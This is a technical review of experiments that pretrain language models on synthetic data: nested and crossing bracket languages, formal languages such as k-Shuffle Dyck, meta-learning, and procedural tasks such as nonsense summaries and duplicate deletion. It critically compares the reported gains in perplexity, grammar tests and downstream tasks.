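| Members of a pair | Arrangement | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Nested | 203.8 | 212.4 |
| Identical | Crossing | 232.9 | 191.9 |
| Different | Nested | 175.7 | 160.6 |
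| Different | Crossing | 187.2 | 175.7 |

Ri and Tsuruoka conclude from the lower half of the table, with its more language-like pairs, that nesting is useful. For the Transformer, nesting improves perplexity by 15.1 points there, or 0.09 in loss. But with identical members, crossing pairs win by 20.5 points, or 0.10 in loss. (The repeated 175.7 has the same standard deviation both times, so one of the two may be a copying error.)

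Different members lowered perplexity in all four comparisons, most of all for the nested Transformer, so the table supports them more clearly than it supports nesting. One possible reason for the larger benefit with nesting is that when members are identical, a network has to use all the preceding tokens to determine whether a token opens or closes a pair. Separate openers and closers make this unnecessary, which may matter most when pairs have to close in a strict order.

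In a second experiment, Ri and Tsuruoka pretrained Transformers by masked prediction and used them, with their weights frozen, in a parser that finds which English word depends on which. Pairs with different members again did better than pairs with identical ones, and nested pairs again did better than crossing ones. Pretraining on the co-occurrence corpus was no better than using random weights this time, so learning co-occurrence seems to help with predicting words but not with finding the links between them.

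#### What the networks retained

To explain these results, Ri and Tsuruoka measured how much information about nearby tokens each network preserves. They ran random sequences through the frozen networks and trained linear classifiers to identify the token one position away, two away and so on, using only the output vector at the current position. Networks pretrained on independent tokens preserved less of this information than untrained ones, which explains why random text can be worse than no pretraining. Among the masked-prediction networks, those trained on nested pairs preserved the two tokens on either side much better than those trained on crossing pairs.

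Ri and Tsuruoka suggest that the transferable knowledge is "position-aware context dependence", meaning that a token can be partly predicted from its neighbors at particular positions. In English, for example, a word that follows *the* is probably a noun or an adjective. This account explains the masked networks' results and the damage from random text well. It explains the next-token networks' results less well, because nested pairs with different members transferred best but didn't score highest in the classifier test.

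The better local memory may also come from the short distance between paired tokens rather than from nesting. In the nested corpus, a pair closes at the next position at least 60% of the time. In the crossing corpus, which places tokens at random, paired tokens in a 20-token sentence are seven positions apart on average. The nested corpus therefore gives far more practice with immediate neighbors, and crossing pairs with equally short distances might do the same.

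### Crossing pairs with links of equal length

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Pretrain on just structure*, another version of *Injecting structural hints*, removed this difference. They measured the distances between paired tokens in their nested corpus and placed the crossing pairs at the same distances, adjusting slightly where two tokens would have landed on the same position. Both corpora had a billion tokens, drawn from 250 openers and 250 closers. They pretrained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer next-token Transformer, then gave it new embeddings and trained all its weights on English, Japanese or Basque.

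Crossing pairs now gave the lowest perplexity and nested pairs the second lowest. Both did far better than a corpus that repeats each run of ten random tokens, which beat random tokens. Repetition gave a weak result even though half the tokens in that corpus have an exact match earlier. The match is always ten positions back, so a network can copy it without searching. Links between tokens apparently help much more when their distance varies and the network has to find the right partner.

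Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also mixed the two rules. Letting 1% of the openers in a nested corpus break the nesting improved perplexity by 5 points on average, and letting 10% do so improved it by 9. A sequence of 512 tokens has about 256 pairs, so the 1% mixture contains only two or three exceptions per sequence. Perhaps a few exceptions are enough to change what the network has to learn. In a strictly nested sequence, only the latest open bracket can close next, so the network doesn't need the others to predict the next closing bracket. If any open bracket might close, keeping track of them all helps.

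Papadimitriou and Jurafsky offer a linguistic interpretation, in which languages are mostly nested but contain some crossing links. In Swiss German, for instance, a series of objects can come before the series of verbs they belong to, in the same order. If crossing pairs helped because they resemble such sentences, they should help more with languages that have more crossing links. Riazhskykh and colleagues found no stable correlation of this kind in six European languages. That counts somewhat against the interpretation, but their gains varied so much between seeds that they could easily have missed a weak effect.

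#### Does the distribution of tokens matter?

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also compared two corpora of random tokens, one uniform and one Zipfian. The Zipfian corpus prepared GPT-2 better for English, even though its 500 tokens had no connection with the 50,257 in the English vocabulary. But when they combined Zipfian frequencies with nested or crossing pairs, perplexity fell in some cases and rose in others.

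A later experiment found no effect of skewed word frequencies in a more language-like corpus. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) derived a probabilistic grammar from an English treebank and generated sentences with either Zipfian or uniform word frequencies. They pretrained GPT-2-small on these sentences, then trained it on a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Both versions lowered the loss compared with a random start, and their loss curves overlapped. Together with Chiang and Lee's result for pairs, this suggests that skewed frequencies add little once a corpus has other structure to learn.

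Veitsman and colleagues also found that the lower loss didn't reliably improve scores on linguistic tests, where the effects were around one percentage point or less. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky measured only perplexity, which they acknowledge is a coarse measure. Their ranking of crossing and nested pairs may not hold when networks are tested on what they can do with the language.

### Two later tests

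Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, compared nested and crossing brackets in a Transformer with only 8 million weights, using simple children's stories as the target. Their crossing generator opens brackets exactly as often as the nested one, but closes a random open bracket instead of the latest. This keeps the average distance between paired brackets the same. They also created a third corpus that combines crossing brackets with Chiang and Lee's shuffled blocks. Each stretch of 16 tokens uses eight neighboring bracket types, so the network can infer from context which types are in use and which tokens are still to come.

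When Budnikov and Yamshchikov retrained only the embeddings, the loss on English was 2.8 for nested pairs, 2.7 for crossing pairs and 2.4 for the combined corpus. Also retraining the last layer and the normalization weights lowered the losses to 2.4, 2.4 and 2.0. They count differences of up to 0.2 as close, so nested and crossing pairs perform about equally, and the extra pattern in the combined corpus helps. All of these losses are far above the 1.2 of a network trained on the stories from the start.

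The results on a set of 120 fill-in-the-blank questions are much weaker, though Budnikov and Yamshchikov claim they confirm that the combined corpus is better. The score is the average difference in log-probability between the right and wrong answers. With only the embeddings retrained, the combined corpus came last (0.14, against 0.15 for nested pairs and 0.16 for crossing pairs). With more weights retrained, it scored 0.23 and crossing pairs scored 0.22, compared with 0.44 for a network trained only on English.

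Budnikov and Yamshchikov found that after pretraining on brackets, the embeddings formed two clusters, one for openers and one for closers. They saw no such division among English words, though one might be expected if the network reused its bracket rules directly. They suggest that the network adapts its existing computations to English in arbitrary ways, so a source only has to be complex enough to produce useful computations. However, the embeddings are only the first step of the computation, and later layers could still match words the way they matched brackets.

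The second test comes from *Pretraining Language Models with LoRA and Artificial Languages* (Kumar, Lango and Dušek, 2025), which pretrained the 12-layer BERT-base on either nested or crossing brackets with matched link lengths, froze it, and trained small added matrices (the LoRA of the title) on 10 million words of English. The model pretrained on crossing brackets averaged 53.5% across two tests of grammar and one of world knowledge, compared with 52.6% for the model pretrained on nested brackets. Guessing gives 50%.

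This is weak support for crossing pairs. Both networks started with word embeddings from a separate model already trained on the English text, and Kumar and colleagues report no run with those embeddings but without brackets. With random embeddings, a network pretrained on crossing pairs scored 49.4%, slightly below the 49.8% of one without any brackets.

### Why nesting wins in some studies and not in others

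In the original LSTM experiment on Spanish, nested and crossing pairs had tied. The later studies changed several conditions at once:

| Study | Weights trained on the target | Members of a pair | Link lengths | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Lee | All | Identical | Crossing longer | Crossing, or a tie without STS-B |
| Ri and Tsuruoka | Embeddings | Identical | Crossing longer | Nested (LSTM), crossing (Transformer) |
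| Ri and Tsuruoka | Embeddings | Different | Crossing longer | Nested |
| Papadimitriou and Jurafsky | All | Different | Matched | Crossing |
| Budnikov and Yamshchikov | Embeddings, then some layers | Different | Same average | Tie |
| Kumar and colleagues | Small added matrices | Different | Matched | Crossing, slightly |

Freezing is one possible reason for the disagreement, but it can't account for the pattern by itself. Perhaps nesting gives a computation that works better unchanged, while crossing gives a better starting point when all the weights keep training, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. That wouldn't explain why Ri and Tsuruoka's frozen Transformer did better with crossing pairs when the members were identical, or why Budnikov and Yamshchikov found a tie when they trained only the embeddings.

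Using different tokens for openers and closers doesn't explain it either. This change reversed the ranking in Ri and Tsuruoka's Transformer, but Papadimitriou and Jurafsky also used different tokens, and crossing pairs ranked higher in their results.

Link length fits the results somewhat better. Among the studies with separate openers and closers, nesting beat crossing only where the crossing links were longer, and it tied or lost where the lengths were similar. Whether long links hurt may depend on the target task. Ri and Tsuruoka tested single sentences, where nearby words matter most, while most of Chiang and Lee's tasks require a network to compare two sentences. If this explanation is right, Ri and Tsuruoka measured the benefit of short links rather than of nesting.

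This explanation rests on a few results from very different networks. The number of bracket types also varied, from 250 in Papadimitriou and Jurafsky's experiment to 16,000 in Ri and Tsuruoka's, and each rare type appears far less often when there are thousands of types. None of these studies ran the comparison needed to separate these causes. It would use one network, frozen in some runs and fully trainable in others, and test both arrangements at matched link lengths, with both identical and different members.

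## Bracket languages before ordinary pretraining

The studies of nested and crossing pairs mostly examined which features of the data matter. Hu and colleagues also asked whether a Transformer can learn the rule behind the brackets. A network that learns only patterns for strings of familiar lengths may transfer little to English.

They used two classifications from theoretical computer science to make their two conditions precise. The first condition is hierarchical structure, and the second is a rule that Transformers can learn and extend to longer strings.

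### What a Transformer can check by counting

A formal language is a set of strings that follow a rule. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks formal languages by the memory a machine needs to check a string against the rule. For a regular language, a fixed number of states is enough. A context-free language such as *k*-Dyck may need a stack, and a context-sensitive one such as *k*-Shuffle Dyck may need more than a stack. Most grammar in human languages is context-free, with a few exceptions such as the Swiss German verbs.

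This ranking poorly predicts which languages Transformers can learn, since they can learn some context-free languages but fail on some regular ones. For the second condition, Hu and colleagues therefore used C-RASP, a small programming language from Yang and Chiang's *Counting Like Transformers* (2024). For every language that a C-RASP program can define, there is a Transformer that can recognize it. A program can count how many positions so far meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine the results with *and* and *not*. Counting suits a Transformer because a head that spreads its attention evenly computes the share of earlier positions with a given property. But a C-RASP program can't use a condition that relates two positions, such as "these two brackets form a pair".

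With a single bracket type, a program can check whether a string is balanced by counting. The string is balanced if, reading from left to right, closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and the totals match at the end. For *k*-Shuffle Dyck, the program can make the same check for each type separately.

Counting brackets is not enough for *k*-Dyck with two or more types. The opening `( [` requires the ending `] )`, and the opening `[ (` requires `) ]`, but both openings contain one bracket of each type, so their counts match. With *k* types, *n* opening brackets can form *kⁿ* sequences, each requiring a different ending. Remembering the sequence takes a number of bits proportional to *n*, while a C-RASP program can pass on only about log *n* bits.

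Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that Transformers will generalize to longer inputs on languages that C-RASP can define, and their experiments supported this. The proof assumes an idealized learning procedure, as *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes, so it doesn't guarantee length generalization under ordinary training.

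Hu and colleagues chose four languages that combine these properties differently:

| Language | Example | Chomsky class | Hierarchical | In C-RASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ( ( ) ) | Context-free | Yes | Yes |
| *k*-Dyck | ( [ { } ] ) | Context-free | Yes | No |
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | ( [ { ] ) } | Context-sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| *ww* (a string and its copy) | 1 2 3 1 2 3 | Context-sensitive | No | No |

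### Generating a string by hand

The generator for *k*-Shuffle Dyck keeps a count of open brackets for each type. If nothing is open, it must open a bracket. Otherwise it opens or closes one with equal probability. With two types, it might produce the following string:

| Step | Choice | String so far | Open ( | Open [ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Must open | ( | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Open | ( [ | 1 | 1 |
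| 3 | Open | ( [ ( | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | Close | ( [ ( ] | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | Close | ( [ ( ] ) | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | Close | ( [ ( ] ) ) | 0 | 0 |

Step 4 would break the rule of *k*-Dyck, because the square pair crosses the round bracket that opened inside it.

By default, the published generator also closes a bracket whenever 16 are open. With that limit, a finite-state machine could check every string, though it would need more than 10¹⁶ states for 64 bracket types. So the training strings technically come from a regular language, and the table classifies the versions without a limit.

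### Results with 160 million weights

Hu and colleagues trained models with 160 million weights from Pythia, an open family of next-token Transformers. Each model trained first on one formal language for 500 to 4,000 steps, then on C4, a corpus of web text, for 10,000 steps, or about 665 million tokens. The *k*-Dyck and *k*-Shuffle Dyck corpora had 64 bracket types, and all three Dyck corpora had the same distribution of depths.

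Besides the loss on web text, they measured grammatical judgment and verbatim retrieval. BLiMP tests grammar with pairs of sentences such as *Diane watched Alan* and *Diane screamed Alan*. The score is how often the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, and guessing gives 50%. In the verbatim retrieval test, a passage contains the same list of nouns twice, and a low loss on the second list means the model can use the first to predict it.

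The table shows each language at its best training length, while the controls had 500 steps:

| First phase | Loss on web text | BLiMP | Retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k*-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8% | 3.297 |
| *k*-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9% | 3.338 |
| Held-out web text | 3.754 | 71.0% | 3.354 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 71.7% | 3.373 |
| None | 3.780 | 71.0% | 3.393 |
| *ww* | 3.792 | 71.4% | 3.341 |
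| Random integers | 3.798 | 71.2% | 3.409 |
| Random binary digits | 3.810 | 71.2% | 3.416 |

All three Dyck languages lowered the loss, while random strings raised it, so the gain doesn't come just from extra training steps. *k*-Shuffle Dyck helped most after 500 steps and *k*-Dyck after about 1,000, and training on brackets for longer gave worse results. In a separate comparison of *k*-Shuffle Dyck with 32, 64, 128 and 256 bracket types, 128 worked best.

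The losses offer little evidence for the C-RASP condition. *k*-Dyck is outside C-RASP but practically tied with *k*-Shuffle Dyck, and it beat 1-Dyck, which meets both conditions. 1-Dyck has only two distinct tokens, though, which may have hurt its result. *ww* fails both conditions, so its poor result can't show which of them matters. The better evidence for the condition is that *k*-Shuffle Dyck reached its best result in half as many steps and led to better retrieval.

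The BLiMP results are also weak. Hu and colleagues emphasize that all four formal languages improved grammaticality judgments while extra web text didn't. But the largest improvement was 0.9 points, less than the baseline's spread of 1.1 points. Even training on random strings first gave a score slightly above the baseline.

Retrieval improved more clearly, by 0.096 for *k*-Shuffle Dyck, with spreads of about 0.01. Training on *ww*, which gives practice at copying, improved retrieval about as much as *k*-Dyck did but made the model worse at predicting web text. Better retrieval is therefore not enough to lower the loss, though it may still be necessary.

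#### How much extra web text helps

A control model that spent its first 500 steps on held-out web text achieved two thirds of the loss reduction from *k*-Shuffle Dyck (0.026 compared with 0.039). The difference looks even smaller when measured in training steps. Hu and colleagues calculate that each step of the first phase replaces 7.15 steps of ordinary pretraining for *k*-Shuffle Dyck and 6.65 for web text. Over 500 steps, the net savings are about 31% and 28%.

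The loss falls very slowly toward the end of training, so even a small improvement corresponds to many steps. This is why 500 steps of web text could replace over 3,000 later ones, and why a large saving in tokens can come from a small difference in loss.

### Results with a billion weights

Hu and colleagues then trained a Pythia model with a billion weights on 1.63 billion tokens of web text. With 500 steps of *k*-Shuffle Dyck first, the model reached the baseline's final loss after 1.10 billion tokens, the 33% saving mentioned earlier. The baseline had no first phase, so some of the saving may come from having any useful first phase, as in the smaller models, though *k*-Shuffle Dyck still outperformed the controls.

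The original figure came from one run, but Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, found an average saving of 29% with *k*-Shuffle Dyck over three seeds. They used the same model size and number of steps, but sequences half as long, so their models saw about 0.8 billion tokens of web text. 1-Dyck gave no saving in their experiment even though it is hierarchical and in C-RASP, so meeting both conditions isn't enough to produce a saving.

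Together, these runs are reasonable evidence that a brief phase of *k*-Shuffle Dyck speeds up this model's early training on web text. They don't show that it produces a better model after full training. Hu's model saw 1.6 tokens per weight and Mita's about 0.8, while Riazhskykh and colleagues put the recommended amount at 20 to 25 or more.

### Cues to the matching bracket

Mita and colleagues doubted that abstract brackets were the best preparation for language. Their corpus, MP-STRUCT, is based on Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program, an attempt to derive grammar from a few basic operations. The generator combines elements into phrases, makes subject and verb agree in number, and moves some elements to the front of the sentence, leaving a marker called a trace in the original position. It then removes the words and outputs only the brackets, category labels, features and traces.

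MP-STRUCT saved 29% of the training steps, the same as *k*-Shuffle Dyck, and removing any of its three operations raised the final loss. But BLiMP accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 75.8% without a first phase and 76.4% with *k*-Shuffle Dyck. So a corpus modeled on linguistic theory made training more efficient but did not improve grammar judgments. That result is hard to explain if the benefit comes from learning grammar in advance.

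When the models trained on English with the words of each sentence reversed, the one that started with *k*-Shuffle Dyck learned it about as easily as normal English, while the one that started with MP-STRUCT learned it less easily. Mita and colleagues consider that model's bias more human-like. The bias probably comes from the MP-STRUCT generator, which always moves elements to the left, and it didn't lead to a larger saving on normal English.

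#### An ambiguous string and an unambiguous one

A simplified version called MP-STRUCT CORE did slightly better than *k*-Shuffle Dyck, with an average saving of 31%. Mita and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can find the opening bracket that matches a closing one.

In the string generated above, ( [ ( ] ) ), two round brackets are open when the first ) appears. It could belong to either of them, and nothing in the string settles the matter. A simplified string in the style of MP-STRUCT CORE looks like this:

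[ C ( [ T { [ V ] } ] ) ]

Square brackets mark phrases, and the other brackets mark dependencies between elements. C, T and V are landmarks that stand for the main elements of clause, tense and verb phrases. When } appears, only one { is open, and it comes right after T. Similarly, only one ( is open when ) appears, and it comes right after C. A model can use these landmarks to find where to attend.

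This explanation is plausible, but there are several problems with the evidence:

- **The difference is small.** The savings of 31% and 29% have spreads of 5.5 and 6.8 percentage points, over three seeds. At 3 billion weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues found the opposite order, with average benchmark gains of 0.9 points for MP-STRUCT CORE and 1.3 for *k*-Shuffle Dyck.
- **Ambiguity is rare with 64 bracket types.** If five brackets are open and their types are random, a closing bracket has more than one possible partner only about 6% of the time. With four types, it is about 68%. Mita and colleagues did build a more ambiguous control with four dependency types, and MP-STRUCT CORE achieved a lower loss. But the 29% figure comes from the version with 64 types.
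- **The landmarks add new tokens.** Mita and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the size of the vocabulary and perhaps how predictable the strings are, so reduced ambiguity may not be the cause.

A model doesn't have to resolve the ambiguity in *k*-Shuffle Dyck, because both ways of pairing the round brackets allow the same continuations. It only needs to track the number of unclosed brackets of each type. Ambiguity could still matter if it discourages the model from learning to look up a specific earlier token, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

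Mita and colleagues also argue that MP-STRUCT CORE lies outside C-RASP, which would mean that a useful first language doesn't have to be in C-RASP. They argue this because landmarks must stand immediately before their brackets, which relates two positions. But this condition excludes the language only from the basic version of C-RASP. Huang and colleagues also proved their result for an extended version that allows relations between nearby positions, so the adjacency condition doesn't show that a Transformer would fail on longer strings. The success of *k*-Dyck in Hu's experiment is a better counterexample, because *k*-Dyck is excluded by a different argument, based on how much information has to pass through the string.

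### Training a network to learn new languages quickly

In pre-pretraining, a network learns one formal language, which may happen to give it good starting weights for English. Meta-learning searches for good starting weights directly. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used meta-learning to try to give LSTMs a preference for simple rules.

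They began with a program that builds formal languages from a few basic operations, such as joining and repeating strings, and makes languages with short descriptions more probable. Training then consisted of thousands of episodes:

1. Draw a language from the program, with one set of strings for training and another for testing.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the first set.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the second set.
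4. Adjust the *original* network's weights so that a new copy would learn this language better.

McCoy and Griffiths tested the resulting network on 56 languages it had not been trained on. It learned them from nearly as few examples as a Bayesian model, which explicitly weighs how simple each possible rule is against how well it fits the data. An ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples.

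The benefit for English was larger with less data. With all 8.5 million words of a corpus of parents' speech to children, perplexity improved only from 19.75 to 19.67. For a small network with one thirty-second of the data, it improved from 57.4 to 51.2. The meta-trained network was also better at handling repeated structures such as *the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen*. The method worked less well with Transformers, and ordinary pretraining was a poor substitute for meta-learning in this setting.

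#### A preference for simplicity or a set of mechanisms

It isn't clear that the network acquired a bias toward simple rules. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) meta-trained LSTMs on 5,000 formal languages, drawing simple languages more often in some runs and complex ones in others. If networks acquire the bias in their training data, those that saw complex languages more often should be worse at learning simple ones from a few examples. But the two groups performed equally well.

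They then tried meta-training on a single language, changing which symbols it used from episode to episode. One such language was *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*, whose strings, such as *aabbcc*, have equal numbers of each letter. A single context-free or context-sensitive language could help as much as all 5,000 languages, while regular languages gave little or no consistent benefit. This fits the view that the network acquires reusable mechanisms, such as counters, and that the variety of the data matters less.

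Goodale and colleagues repeated the experiment with GRUs, recurrent networks similar to LSTMs but unable to keep an unlimited count. The GRUs gained nothing from meta-training, which supports the idea that LSTMs learn to count, although Goodale and colleagues didn't look for counters inside the networks. Some test languages were closely related to the training ones, such as *aⁿbⁿ* when the training language was *aⁿbⁿcⁿ*. This may have made training on one language look more broadly useful than it is.

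The counting explanation resembles the one for *k*-Shuffle Dyck, whose rule requires one counter per bracket type. Hu and colleagues also found that attention heads important for brackets stayed important for English, which suggests some mechanism carries over. But Goodale and colleagues studied only recurrent networks and formal languages, so their results don't show that a Transformer reuses bracket counters when it processes English.

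*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors..."* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) agrees that McCoy and Griffiths found a favorable starting point, not a preference for simplicity. When there were few examples, the original experiments trained on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes. When Well and colleagues continued training, the loss on new strings began to rise, because nothing in the training objective favored simple rules.

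They also tested how well one of McCoy and Griffiths's networks could count. After training on 1,000 strings of *aⁿbⁿ*, none with *n* above 16, it correctly predicted the end of the string up to *n* = 38 and then failed at every length up to 1,000. With 100,000 training strings, it was correct only up to *n* = 45. An exact counter would work at any length, so this network seems to have learned to count only approximately.

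## Nonsense words and simple procedural tasks

Bracket languages have a grammar but no meaning. Some researchers have removed the grammar too and trained networks on simple operations, such as copying a sentence, replacing one symbol with another or deleting duplicates. If a network then gets better at summarizing news or translating Burmese, it may be reusing the operation it practiced. But the gain may also come only from better starting weights, regardless of which operation it practiced.

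### Summaries of meaningless documents

Krishna and colleagues made a vocabulary of 5,000 three-letter strings and wrote sentences of 5 to 15 words by drawing each word independently, with every string equally likely. To choose tasks for the network to perform on these documents, they read ten summaries from each of 14 domains, including news, patents and conversations, and listed 21 operations that the summaries seemed to require, such as copying a sentence that contains a keyword or finding the largest number in the text. Each training example combines three operations, and keywords in the document indicate which ones.

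Wu, Li and Liang, who later reused this task, give a shorter example with two operations:

| Sentence in the document | What the summary does with it |
|---|---|
| `dkb spf hpd vfb nwg.` | Leaves it out |
| `uwa lja oyg mjg ige.` | Leaves it out |
| `lqc rbb oeh d10_keyword_1 vwg zob jdf quc.` | Copies it, because of its keyword |
| `d3_keyword_7 vgc bge epf slb ecd.` | States whether its keyword is positive or negative |

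The target summary is `lqc rbb oeh d10_keyword_1 vwg zob jdf quc. the keyword was negative.`

Krishna and colleagues trained T5-small, a Transformer with 60 million weights that reads one text and writes another, on 100,000 nonsense examples. They then fine-tuned it on four sets of real summaries. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one:

| Pretraining | CNN and Daily Mail | Basketball reports | XSum news | Film reviews |
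|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 9.9 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 10.2 |
| Operations on nonsense | 35.2 | 39.1 | 20.4 | 15.7 |
| Same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.1 | 38.6 | 22.3 | 19.2 |
| Standard T5 pretraining | 39.4 | 37.5 | 29.2 | 24.7 |

On the first two datasets, pretraining on nonsense closed an average of 95% of the gap between random weights and standard pretraining, and real text worked no better. On the other two, where the summaries are much shorter, nonsense closed only 37% of the gap and real text worked better.

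The 95% figure depends on a very weak baseline. Without pretraining, an LSTM summarizer with 4.4 million weights scored 29.7 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, three times the score of the much larger T5. Wu, Li and Liang trained T5-small from random weights with a different optimizer and got 18.9. Nonsense pretraining may therefore have helped partly because T5 trained so badly on 10,000 news articles alone.

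### From logical inference to deleting duplicates

*LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar approach to mathematics. It started from the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, abduction and induction. Suppose all the beans in a bag are white (the rule) and a handful came from that bag (the case). Deduction infers that the handful is white (the result). Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result, and induction infers the rule from the case and the result.

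Their version replaces the beans with symbols:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | `A*A+B=C` |
| Case | `A: a, B: b, C: d+e` |
| Result | `a*a+b=d+e` |

The network receives two of these strings and has to write the third. The rules in the training data are random strings that needn't be valid equations, and the symbols change from one example to the next, so the network can't learn what any symbol means.

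After two hours of this training on one GPU, the network did better on four datasets of computer-checked proofs. A mixture of the three tasks raised its accuracy at filling in a missing step from 20.4% to 26.9%. For lemmas that hadn't appeared in training, its accuracy at naming the next lemma rose from 15.8% to 29.8%. Pretraining on English–German translation took 40 times as much computation and lowered accuracy at filling in missing steps to 17.2%.

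The network probably didn't learn three kinds of reasoning. Wu, Rabe and colleagues don't expect that it did, and describe Peirce's categories only as an inspiration. Pretraining on each task separately gave similar results in the lemma test (25.0% to 26.0%). Induction was the best of the three on one dataset, but on another it was worse than no pretraining at completing equations. Pretraining may help because all three tasks involve matching symbols between strings and copying whatever goes with them.

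Wu, Li and Liang looked for the simplest pretraining task that would still help. They wrote 18 tasks that resemble basic Python functions, such as sorting, reversing or counting tokens, and chose two for a full comparison. Set deletes repeated tokens, and Identity copies the input. They pretrained T5-small on a million examples of each task and fine-tuned it on six real tasks. The last column shows how much of the gap between random weights and standard T5 pretraining each source closed, averaged over all six. The sixth task, not listed here, turns questions into database queries.

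| Pretraining | News summaries | Requests to formal commands | Questions on a passage | Java to C# | Chemistry | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 38.6 | 17.2 | 57.0 | 39.2 | 0% |
| Identity | 30.2 | 68.6 | 26.1 | 57.8 | 40.5 | 46% |
| Nonsense summaries | 32.0 | 68.0 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 47% |
| Nested pairs | 27.1 | 65.9 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 40.4 | 49% |
| Set | 32.8 | 71.7 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 40.9 | 65% |
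| LIME | 33.2 | 73.7 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 41.1 | 67% |
| Wikipedia, 10,000 steps | 34.0 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 41.1 | 77% |
| Standard T5 | 35.8 | 81.0 | 77.5 | 61.6 | 43.1 | 100% |

Deleting duplicates (Set) thus helped about as much as the tasks modeled on logic (LIME). The exact percentages are less reliable, because the gap is under five points for both code translation and chemistry, so a one-point difference in score changes a task's share by more than 20 percentage points. Averaged over five seeds, Set and LIME are both at about 61%.

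In the table, pretraining on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps worked better than Set with the same number of steps or LIME with 30,000, which undermines the practical argument that procedural data saves computation. The benefit of procedural pretraining also shrank when there was more data for the real task. LIME raised news summarization scores by 14.3 points with 10,000 training articles, but by only 2.5 with 100,000.

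### Copying as the transferred skill

When pretraining on nonsense words helps, the benefit can't come from knowledge of language, but it could still come from a skill the network learned. Wu, Li and Liang point out that LIME improved summaries even though it doesn't resemble summarizing, and conclude that the source task needn't be designed for the target. Chemistry looks like an even clearer case, because naming the ingredients that would produce a molecule, given its formula, has no obvious connection with deleting duplicates.

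But their target tasks do involve copying, as Set and Identity do. In their chemical example, the answer repeats nearly the whole input formula with a few changes. News summaries repeat names and phrases, answers to questions about a passage are pieces of that passage, and a C# program can keep many of the names in the Java original. A network that has learned to copy could have an advantage in all of these tasks.

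Set did much better than Identity on only one task, answering questions about a passage (48.3 against 26.1). To delete duplicates, a network has to compare tokens, while copying only requires tracking position. Matching a question to the right sentence plausibly depends on comparison too. This fits the idea that operations transfer, though Identity's score comes from a single run.

Krishna and colleagues tested the role of copying more directly. They took three existing pretraining tasks, applied them to nonsense documents, and made versions of two of them in which the network no longer had to copy anything:

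| Task | CNN and Daily Mail | XSum news | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| Put shuffled sentences in order and write them out | 28.6 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Give only the order | 7.2 | 15.0 | 20.0 |
| Fill in a gap and write out the whole document | 34.5 | 20.8 | 36.2 |
| Give only the missing words | 10.2 | 16.1 | 20.4 |
| Write the second half of the document from the first | 9.2 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

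For news, almost the entire gain disappeared when the copying was removed. The LSTM-based summarizer, which has a built-in copying mechanism, gained nothing from nonsense pretraining, which also suggests that the gain comes mostly from learning to copy.

On the basketball reports, by contrast, practice at writing the second half of a random document from the first half raised the score from 4.0 to 33.7, even though the task is impossible because the halves are unrelated. The network could learn only superficial things from this, such as producing several hundred tokens with a period every few words, and no skill at summarizing. That may have been enough to prevent a breakdown on basketball reports, which have by far the longest summaries of the four datasets. Better-conditioned weights would also explain the gain.

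A skill can also be relevant to a task without being useful as pretraining for it. Copying the opening sentences is a strong method for summarizing news, but T5 pretrained only to copy the first sentence scored 9.3 on CNN and Daily Mail, slightly below the baseline. The best single tasks scored about 23 and involved finding several sentences by their keywords and copying them all. Always copying from the same place may not teach a network to copy from other places.

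#### Translation, where copying is the wrong answer

If networks reuse the operation they practiced, copying should be poor preparation for translation. In *Synthetic Pre-Training Tasks for Neural Machine Translation*, He, Blackwood and colleagues (2022) pretrained a Transformer on two million pairs of sentences made of random three-letter words. In the copying task, the two sentences are identical. In the mapping task, the second sentence has the same words in capitals, so the network must learn which capitalized word corresponds to each lowercase one, such as *CEA* for *cea*.

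A third task also changes the word order. The generator splits a sentence at a random point, then splits each part again until only single words remain. At each split, it swaps the two sides with probability 0.15. For example, if it swaps only the two halves of *cea qne jda rnu*, the target is *JDA RNU CEA QNE*. Words in the same part stay together, much as phrases do when translation moves them.

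He and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on real translations into English. The scores are a version of BLEU that counts word pieces:

| Pretraining | Burmese | Indonesian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 18.2 | 14.7 |
| Copying | 3.2 | 16.8 | 12.4 |
| Mapping | 6.7 | 21.8 | 13.4 |
| Mapping and reordering | 11.4 | 23.1 | 14.4 |
| Real sentence pairs for fine-tuning | 18,000 | 24,600 | 207,700 |

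Copying did worse than no pretraining for all three languages, and the task most like translation did best of the three tasks. Reordering also brought a larger gain for Burmese, which puts the verb last, than for Indonesian, whose word order is closer to English. These results support the view that operations transfer. However, none of the tasks helped with the larger Turkish dataset.

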